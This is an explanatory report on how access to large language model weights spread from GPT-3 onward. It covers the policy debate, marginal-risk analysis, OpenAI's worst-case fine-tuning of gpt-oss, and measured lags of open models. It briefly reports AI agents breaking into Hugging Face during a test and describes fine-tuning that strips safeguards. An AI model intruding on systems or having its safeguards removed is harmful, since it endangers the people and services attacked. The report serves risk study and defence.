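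EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model was only about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI never trained the full-sized copy it had set out to make. Many people still lacked the hardware to run the smaller model. When one researcher announced on Twitter that anyone could download it for free, someone replied, "Download to what". CoreWeave and a partner sold access to the model through GooseAI, one of OpenAI's cheaper rivals.

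### The models and their dates

Companies with more money trained models at least as large as GPT-3, but released none of the weights until May 2022. The table lists the main models, with EleutherAI's two largest for comparison.

| Date announced | Model | Developer | Parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | Largest version private |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | Private at first |
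| Summer 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Open |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | API |
| Autumn 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | API |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Private |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Private |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Open |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Private |
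| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Gated download |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | Open |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | 130 billion | Download, probably on application |

OPT-175B appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and BLOOM between 25 and 26 months after it. BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's full size that anyone could download, although the Russian company Yandex had published the smaller YaLM (100 billion parameters) a few weeks earlier. Rethink Priorities says in one place that users needed approval to download GLM-130B and in another that anyone could download it.

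None of these models matched GPT-3 exactly. OPT-175B scored on average two percentage points below GPT-3 across 14 standard tests. Cottier defined a replication as a model with an identical design and scores within 2% of the original, so he counted OPT-175B as one, but he has since written that he probably would not do so now. He guessed that BLOOM fell short of GPT-3 by a similar amount on most tasks, though its makers trained it on many more languages. GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3.

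All these comparisons are with the GPT-3 of 2020, which OPT-175B roughly matched. By mid-2022 OpenAI also had instruction-following versions, which OPT-175B and BLOOM did not match. Robin had listed such versions among the ways to stay ahead of an open rival, along with a faster and more reliable service.

### What it cost to copy GPT-3

In 2022, Cottier tried to quantify what had slowed the copies down. The figures below are his own judgements, each given as a best guess and a range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

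| Quantity | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for GPT-3's final training run | $12 million | $5–33 million |
| The same, plus failed attempts and experiments | $49 million | $15–130 million |
| Computing for OPT-175B's final training run | $1.7 million | $1.5–2.3 million |
| The same, plus failed attempts and experiments | $6 million | $4–10 million |
| Share of a copy's computing cost saved by GPT-3's published hyperparameters | 8% | 1–20% |
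| Time EleutherAI would have saved on GPT-NeoX-20B if OpenAI had published its training code | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Time Meta would have saved on OPT-175B in the same case | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Researchers who could get OPT-175B in its first year | 1,000 | 200–3,000 |

Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters saved about $440,000 on a project the size of OPT-175B. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Bad choices can ruin an expensive run, so developers usually test several on smaller models first. Cottier's intuition was that finding good settings takes 35% of a project's computing, but a researcher at an AI company told him about 10%. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, and then halved it because a copier could have borrowed settings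 from other published models.

He had better evidence for some of the other figures. EleutherAI worked on its training code for more than a year, mostly with part-time volunteers, so finished code would clearly have saved it time. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers only about 11 weeks, so there was much less time to save. He based the number of researchers who could get OPT-175B on Meta's application form, which asked for an affiliation and relevant publications.

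The cost estimates are rough. Elsewhere in the series, Cottier puts the computing cost of a copy of GPT-3 at $13 million, with a range from $4 million to $36 million. The $13 million estimate is about twice his figure for OPT-175B. He thought skill and money could partly replace each other. He estimated that with about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have copied GPT-3. With $10 million, a developer could make more mistakes and would need only about four people, with a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion parameters.

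Even with these uncertainties, the final run clearly became much cheaper in two years, by a factor of seven on his best guesses. Much of the saving came from hardware, as Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 OpenAI had used.

Pilz and colleagues describe the general pattern with a formula in which an investment *i* buys *h(i)* operations, which produce a model with performance *a(h(i))*. Better chips improve *h* and better algorithms improve *a*, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements also let the richest developers build a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A restricted model therefore becomes easier to copy, usually after its developer has moved on to a stronger one. Two years after GPT-3, the start-up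 Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

Software and data published by others also made copying easier. Nvidia and Microsoft had each released software for training large models across many chips, and developers used Nvidia's to build OPT-175B, BLOOM, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and GPT-NeoX-20B. Black told Cottier that the two tools were frustrating to use but he was glad to have them. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on text from The Pile. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, tools and smaller models help people reproduce a large model that its developer never released.

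### What academics could study through the API

OPT-175B and BLOOM were meant to help researchers, who already had some access to GPT-3. Shevlane found a small research field growing around GPT-3's API. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested the model on high school mathematics problems. Abubakar Abid and colleagues found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues measured how truthfully it answered questions. Ethan Perez and colleagues questioned OpenAI's claim that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. They argued that its success depended partly on users trying different prompts, which takes more examples than the final prompt contains.

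All this work needed only GPT-3's outputs. Researchers could not see its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. EleutherAI studied activations in its own models by training a small classifier on one layer at a time, for example to recognise rude text. The classifier performed better with each deeper layer until the last, where its performance fell sharply. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could run that experiment on GPT-3, or change a group of its weights to test what those weights did.

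OpenAI didn't publish the training data either. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Jan thought this undermined claims that GPT-3 could do things it had never been trained to do, because outsiders could not check whether the answers were in its training text. Outsiders also could not compare versions of the model from different points in its training, as Anthropic did with its own model to study a sudden jump in ability.

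Quotas limited even the research that the API allowed. One academic described a student who had to decide which experiments were worth running on the largest model, then hurried to use up the remaining quota before the month ended.

Robin thought the loss was smaller than it looked, since researchers who study the insides of models still had plenty to learn from small ones. This is fair for some basic questions, but small models can't be used to study abilities that appear only in large ones. Shevlane makes a better argument, that OpenAI could have made its API less limited by offering many versions of GPT-3 from different points in its training, and a way to search the training data without downloading it. But researchers couldn't make OpenAI add these features, whereas they could do as they liked with a model of their own.

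### Restriction and the demand for copies

BigScience, the collective behind BLOOM, gave almost exactly these complaints as its reasons. It said that many academic organisations had no access to models like GPT-3, and that even those with access lacked the training data and intermediate versions needed to study bias, environmental impact and the limits of the models' abilities. French research agencies gave it €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Meta's team said that limited access to large models was hindering work on their robustness, bias and toxicity, and it wanted more people to have a say in how the technology affected society. It also published the logbook of its training run, including its record of breakdowns.

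The two releases met these aims only in part. Cottier counted 73 people in the core teams of the GPT-3-like models for which he had figures, so a gated download for up to 1,000 researchers greatly increased the number who could work with such weights directly. But neither Meta nor BigScience published its complete training dataset, though both drew on public sources. EleutherAI published all of its data.

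The weights may have leaked despite Meta's limits on access. Cottier looked for a public leak soon after the release and found none, but he was only 60% confident that there hadn't been one.

Anyone with 329 gigabytes of storage could download BLOOM. Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people (range 100 to 45,000) knew how to run it on a rented server, but later said he might have overestimated how hard this was. Such a server cost about $240 a day and could produce 150 million words in that time. The same number of words from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000.

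OpenAI's restrictions clearly gave these groups a reason to publish, and may also have encouraged some Chinese developers. OpenAI did not serve China, which in 2020 had the highest share of Google searches for GPT-3 of any country, although few people there use Google. It is less clear that the restrictions caused the spread of GPT-3-class models in general. Most of the companies in the table would have wanted a strong model for their own research or products whatever OpenAI did with its weights. They kept their models private or sold access, as OpenAI had.

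Shevlane saw that OpenAI had an interest in serving academics well, because shutting them out would increase the pressure to build an open copy. By the time OpenAI ended its waiting list, EleutherAI had been working on one for over a year. Clark criticized Google's role, but also urged governments to pay for academics to train their own large models. If those academics had published the weights, as academics normally do, they would have weakened the barrier that protected GPT-3.

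### The paper and the weights

Leahy thought OpenAI had guarded the wrong thing. He compared GPT-3 to the nuclear bomb, whose only secret, as the saying goes, was that it was possible. In his view, publishing the paper did "99.9% of the damage" because it showed every well-funded laboratory that making a language model bigger would make it much more capable. He used the figure loosely, and also told Shevlane that 99.9% of what was interesting about GPT-3 lay in its intermediate layers.

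Cottier's case studies give the argument some support. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers for a GPT-3-class model, but he thought uncertainty about how useful one would be had held them back. He guessed that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. EleutherAI could not afford to search for its own hyperparameters, so it took them from the GPT-3 paper, which probably saved it about two weeks.

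It's much less certain how long the idea would otherwise have stayed hidden. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, by averaging three figures. The trend in computing for typical models implied 25 months, a version adjusted for unusually large models implied two, and an offhand remark by one researcher implied 12. These figures differ too much for their average to mean much. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the team behind Gopher had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push".

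Even that push may not have come entirely from the paper, since GPT-3 became famous only when API users posted their results. If those posts persuaded executives to spend millions on a rival model, OpenAI spread the idea partly through the API, whose restrictions were meant to keep GPT-3 under control.

Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published the weights along with the paper in 2020. Cottier doubted that it would have helped the leading developers much, since they would still have needed chips and engineers to build anything better. For everyone else, it would have removed a cost of millions of dollars. The paper mainly helped organisations that could train a large model, while the weights would have helped the far larger number of people who could only run one. Leahy cared most about a race to build ever more powerful AI, and he was probably right that the paper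 mattered more for that. The weights mattered more for fraud, spam or propaganda by people who could never have trained a GPT-3, and withholding them delayed free access by about two years.

Robin said that before OpenAI released its papers on scaling, staff weighed the benefit of making the field more scientific against the danger that companies and governments would invest heavily and race one another. They found the arguments too abstract to settle. The authors also had their careers to consider, which a published paper would help more than a secret one.

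### Cottier's forecasts

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language model developers would publish less in each following year than they did then. He was 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best models. So far he has been right about the direction. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, design and training settings, but when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the size, the hardware, the amount of computing and the details of the training data. Google offers its strongest Gemini models only through its own products and APIs, and publishes weights only for weaker language models.

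He also expected other developers to keep responding with open releases for at least five years. This required somebody who could match the best models within a year and wanted to share the results, which he thought 70% likely. He named Meta as a candidate, and Meta later published the Llama models. DeepSeek came closer to his standard in January 2025, when it published R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the model R1 rivalled. The five years run until late 2027, and the best closed models are still ahead of the open ones.

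Cottier was less successful in predicting why this would happen. He imagined frustrated researchers persuading a richer organisation to be generous, as with OPT-175B and BLOOM. But Meta and DeepSeek have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights, and they can stop if those reasons no longer apply.

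## The argument over downloadable weights, 2023 to 2026

Meta began to publish its strongest language models only after the weights of one had leaked. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial licence, as it had with OPT-175B the year before. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others. Meta sent takedown notices, but by then it could not get every copy removed.

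Each person a developer approves for a gated download adds to the risk that the model's weights will leak. Suppose each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000.

Cottier found no public leak of OPT-175B, which had similar access restrictions, but LLaMA was much more tempting. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. Within weeks, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford group had spent under $600 fine-tuning that version to follow instructions.

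In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. A year later, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that publishing cost Meta little because it did not sell access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. But in 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available through an API. By then Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open-weight models.

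### The case for restriction

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing most models does more good than harm. They worried that a few highly capable models, which they expected soon, might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Nobody can recall published weights, and people who have them can train away the safeguards, so a developer cannot undo publishing too early. A developer that waits too long can still publish later, which is a good reason to wait if nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

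Supporters of openness often reply that open-source software is safer because more people look for its flaws. Seger and colleagues doubted that this carries over to AI models. Once someone finds a bug in a program, the maintainers can usually fix it, and users want to install the fix. A dangerous ability in a model may have no known fix, and even if there is one, a criminal who values the ability will keep the old copy.

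*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences also offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

Restricting a model also fails if another company publishes a similar one. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and flagged it as a possible aid to people making chemical or biological weapons, while anyone could download R1. They call R1 the more capable model, but Epoch AI's index scores it slightly lower, at 142.2 to Opus 4's 143.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither comparison measures knowledge of weapons, but the models were close enough to show that Anthropic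 could not determine what the public had access to by keeping its own model closed.

Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. This is true of irreversible harm, but the argument applies equally to every new model, so developers cannot use it to decide which ones to publish.

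### The case for openness

A company that downloads a model doesn't have to trust the developer to stay in business, keep its prices down or keep the model available. Nobody can retire a downloaded model as OpenAI retired GPT-3. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It adds that downloadable weights allow private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and safety research that requires the weights, including some of its own.

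Publication also increases competition. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. AISI's tests give an idea of the savings. A long run of its hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model was also weaker.)

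The argument about power is harder to answer. Shevlane was right that publishing a model gives the public no say over how others use it. But publication does let people avoid a company's rules when they consider them unfair, which matters most when no public body oversees the company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the distribution of decision-making power among the main benefits of open weights, along with innovation, competition and transparency.

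Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because Hugging Face employs many people who know how to run such a model and most hospitals do not.

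In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. That autumn Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that if the weights had been released in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. Soon afterwards, a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead.

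### Marginal risk, applied to phishing

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. A criminal who can't download a model may still have a search engine, a closed model and human accomplices. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their framework. The example below applies them to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

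1. **Specify the threat.** Suppose a gang with poor English wants to send a million emails that appear to come from a bank and lead to a fake login page. A tailored message to one company's finance director would be a different threat and would need its own analysis.
2. **Assess the risk without open models.** Gangs sent phishing emails long before language models existed. They can copy a bank's real emails, hire a translator or use a closed model.
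3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email providers check who sent a message, browsers block known fake sites, banks ask for a second proof of identity, and fraud teams look for odd payments. Few of these defences depend on who wrote the text.
4. **Estimate what open weights add.** At 250 words each, the emails would have cost under $700 with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, or about $400 with BLOOM on a rented server. Either cost is small for a gang that expects to rob even a few customers. The main gain is that nobody can refuse the request or close the account. But an email about a blocked bank card looks the same whether a bank or a thief sends it, so a closed model will often write it too.
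5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** A model can word each email differently, which weakens filters that look for repeated text, and it removes the spelling mistakes that used to warn readers. The checks on senders, links and logins still work.
6. **State the assumptions.** This analysis assumes that the gang can get a closed model and wants only the first email. If it wanted software to talk to victims for weeks, the provider of a closed model would have long conversations in which to notice the fraud, and open weights would add more.

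On those assumptions, open weights add little to the risk of mass phishing. The result could be very different for other misuses. Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to assess it in several others, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that many earlier studies had covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions, which explains some of their disagreement.

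When developers apply the framework to one release at a time, they can miss risk that accumulates across releases. If each new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after ten of them attackers are 63% more effective. A regulator would need to compare each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with last month's models.

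The result also depends on what closed developers do. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop strangers from using their best hacking models, attackers have worse alternatives, so publishing an equally good open model adds more risk than it would have before.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after delaying the release over safety concerns. It tried to find out in advance what a well-equipped attacker could do with the larger model, whereas with GPT-2 it had released smaller versions and watched what people did with them.

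*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained private versions of its open-weight model to be as dangerous as it could make them. One specialised in biology and could browse the web. The other specialised in hacking and practised on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI then compared these versions with other open and closed models on its tests for dangerous abilities.

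OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could alter the model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety rules call for stronger protections. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The altered versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was also below High.

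The second question was about marginal risk, or whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and said the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

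This is much better evidence than a test of the model as shipped, because an attacker would modify the model first. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to reach High suggests that they would fail too.

But OpenAI chose the tests and the threshold and wanted to release the model, although outside experts reviewed its method. The tests covered only two areas of misuse and measured what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025, and someone may later find better ways to train or equip the same weights. The result is also weak evidence about later open models. By January 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 147.3 for o3 and 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

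### What governments have decided

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether the government should restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024. Like Kapoor and colleagues, the NTIA looked at marginal risk. It recommended no restrictions for the time being, because the evidence did not justify them, but it did not rule them out for future models. It wanted the government to collect evidence on what open models could do, judge it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to weights.

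This was sensible given the weak evidence, but it relied on a monitoring system that the government still had to build. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged American developers to publish open models.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, if the companies agree. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities and exempts open-weight ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models could be reviewed later if their abilities jumped. It relies on unnamed sources because the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

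The exemption makes more sense if American open models stay well behind the closed ones, because officials will already have tested something stronger. If a company publishes a model near the frontier, the case for the exemption is weaker, because the weights would already be public by the time a jump in ability became obvious, and open weights are the one kind of release that nobody can withdraw.

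American officials have worried more about who makes the open models. The government was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI but had not restricted the Chinese developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that, after a seven-month investigation, two Republican committee chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), but none of these measures would stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model.

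The European Union regulates open-weight models but doesn't ban them. Its AI Act exempts the developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for companies that build on them. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

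That threshold may miss many important models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, so all three fall below it. The European Commission can add a model to the list for other reasons, but it would first have to know about the model.

An EU code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code calls for developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release. China's rules on generative AI also cover open models, but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

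### Publishing weights in stages

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but was useful to science, only verified researchers could download it, as with some medical databases. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biosecurity, and developers would open the model further as evidence of safety came in.

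This improves on the GPT-2 release because each step would depend on tests for dangerous abilities, whereas OpenAI relied largely on model size and a few months of observation. The sandbox is the strongest part because it could give researchers the internal measurements that GPT-3's API withheld, while the developer kept the only copy. The verified download is vulnerable to leaks, as LLaMA's gated release was, and more people will want to leak a more dangerous model. Medical databases are a poor comparison because a thief gains little from most patients' records, whereas a leaked model is useful to anyone who can run it.

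Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them. They hope that technical safeguards will one day survive tampering, but describe current methods as early-stage.

Some Chinese developers have adopted a simpler form of staging. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. The delay gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release, but it's only useful if the developer would do so after a bad result. Neither company had to say in advance what result would be bad enough.

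The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the law to encourage staged release. American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The institute proposes requiring companies that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would help businesses plan, but it would also pressure evaluators to approve models on time.

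### How far open models trail

All these proposals depend on how soon somebody else publishes a model as good as the restricted one. Researchers now measure this lag regularly, and the estimates below are from 2026.

| What the researchers compared | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
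| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

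That test is lenient, and when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of eight, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore support a lag of four months or about twice that, depending on how one measures it.

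Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, points out a further problem with such tests, which run every model in the same simple software even though developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools.

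*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure. It uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counts the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until the next strong open release, release-day figures understate how far behind open models usually are. Those figures also vary a lot, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

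AISI measured only hacking ability, and in July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well on its 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need a security expert, and each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models through a simulated 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI put less weight on this result because it has fewer such exercises, and they lack the active defenders that a real company might have.

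AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's later work suggests that they haven't caught up much further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the gap may not have widened between July and October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

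Results also depend on the kind of hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Chrome, although it beat GLM-5.2. The testing company Vals found a much smaller difference when models broke into two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in WIRED, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model 81%. On the harder network, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

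These figures are not comparable with the 25 or 26 months between the GPT-3 paper and BLOOM, so they don't show that copying has become several times faster. The GPT-3 figure is the time until anyone could download a model of the same size and roughly the same ability as GPT-3. Epoch AI, AISI and Raschka accept an open model of any size or design, as long as it scores as well. Epoch AI also averages over a series of leading models, some much easier to match than others, while AISI measures only hacking ability. GPT-3 was also so far ahead of other models that a company first had to decide that such a model was worth millions of dollars, whereas today's open-weight developers already train large models and know that each new closed one is worth matching.

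### How long restriction can work

If open models trail closed ones by five months, people will be able to download something similar to a new closed model about five months after its release. A developer can therefore delay open access to an ability by restricting its model, but only until a capable rival releases the weights of a similar one.

Whether the delay helps depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they need *D* months and open models trail by *L* months, they finish in time when *D* < *L*. A developer can also give defenders the model *H* months before its general release, which changes the condition to *D* < *L* + *H*. With a lag of five months and a head start of two, defenders get seven months. In that time a browser maker can fix many bugs, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years can't do much, and neither can a country that wants to stockpile a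 new vaccine.

The lag is an average, and defenders can't count on having that much time. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Open models could take longer than usual to catch up, or somebody could steal a closed model's weights, which would make *L* zero.

American law alone would not lengthen the delay by much. By Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese and 93 days behind, while the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States had banned American open-weight releases, people could still have downloaded the Chinese model. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing and American ones had continued, the delay would have been 84 days longer. An agreement covering both countries might lengthen it more, although developers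 elsewhere could still publish.

Closed developers may have some influence over the lag. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill American models on a large scale. If distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' speed, stricter control of accounts and quotas would slow them down as well as keep out individual criminals. In 2020, OpenAI limited users' quotas and the probabilities GPT-3 returned, partly to hinder distillation. But distillation can't explain all of the Chinese companies' speed, since they also publish their own research, and nobody outside these companies knows how far behind they would be without distillation.

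## What wider access has done to misuse

People debating access to language models often treat three questions as one: how many people can use a capability, how much it helps someone who wants to do harm, and how much misuse anyone has observed. Each can change without the others. When OpenAI ended GPT-3's waiting list in 2021, many more people could use the model, but it did not become more useful for fraud. A developer that improves its detectors can also catch more misuse in a year when less of it succeeds.

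### A product of four factors

A simple product keeps the questions apart:

*extra harm = N × m × u × s*

*N* is the number of people with access, and *m* is the share of them who intend harm. *u* is the uplift, or how much better these people do with the model than with the tools they already had. *s* is the share of harmful users whom nobody stops.

The table applies this to a hypothetical model that helps people commit fraud, and all its numbers are invented. Uplift here means the number of extra successful frauds per harmful user per year. The developer counts everyone it stops.

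| Access | People with access | Share intending harm | Extra frauds each | Share not stopped | Extra frauds in total | Users caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a waiting list | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 20% | 4 | 8 |
| API with open sign-up | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 20% | 800 | 1,600 |
| Open sign-up and a better filter | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 5% | 200 | 1,900 |
| Open weights | 50,000 | 1% | 2 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

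A waiting list reduces *N*. If the staff reviewing it can recognise bad applicants, it also reduces *m*. In this example, dropping the list multiplies the harm by 200, even though the model and its filter stay the same.

A filter acts mainly on *s*, though it also lowers *u* for people who get only some of their requests past it.

Publishing the weights raises *s* to nearly 100%, because the developer can no longer stop anyone, though police and websites still can. It probably raises *m* too, since people who were denied API access will look for a model they can use without permission. *N* may be small at first because few people can run a large model, but it grows once somebody hosts the model for others. Users can also raise *u* by fine-tuning the model for their task.

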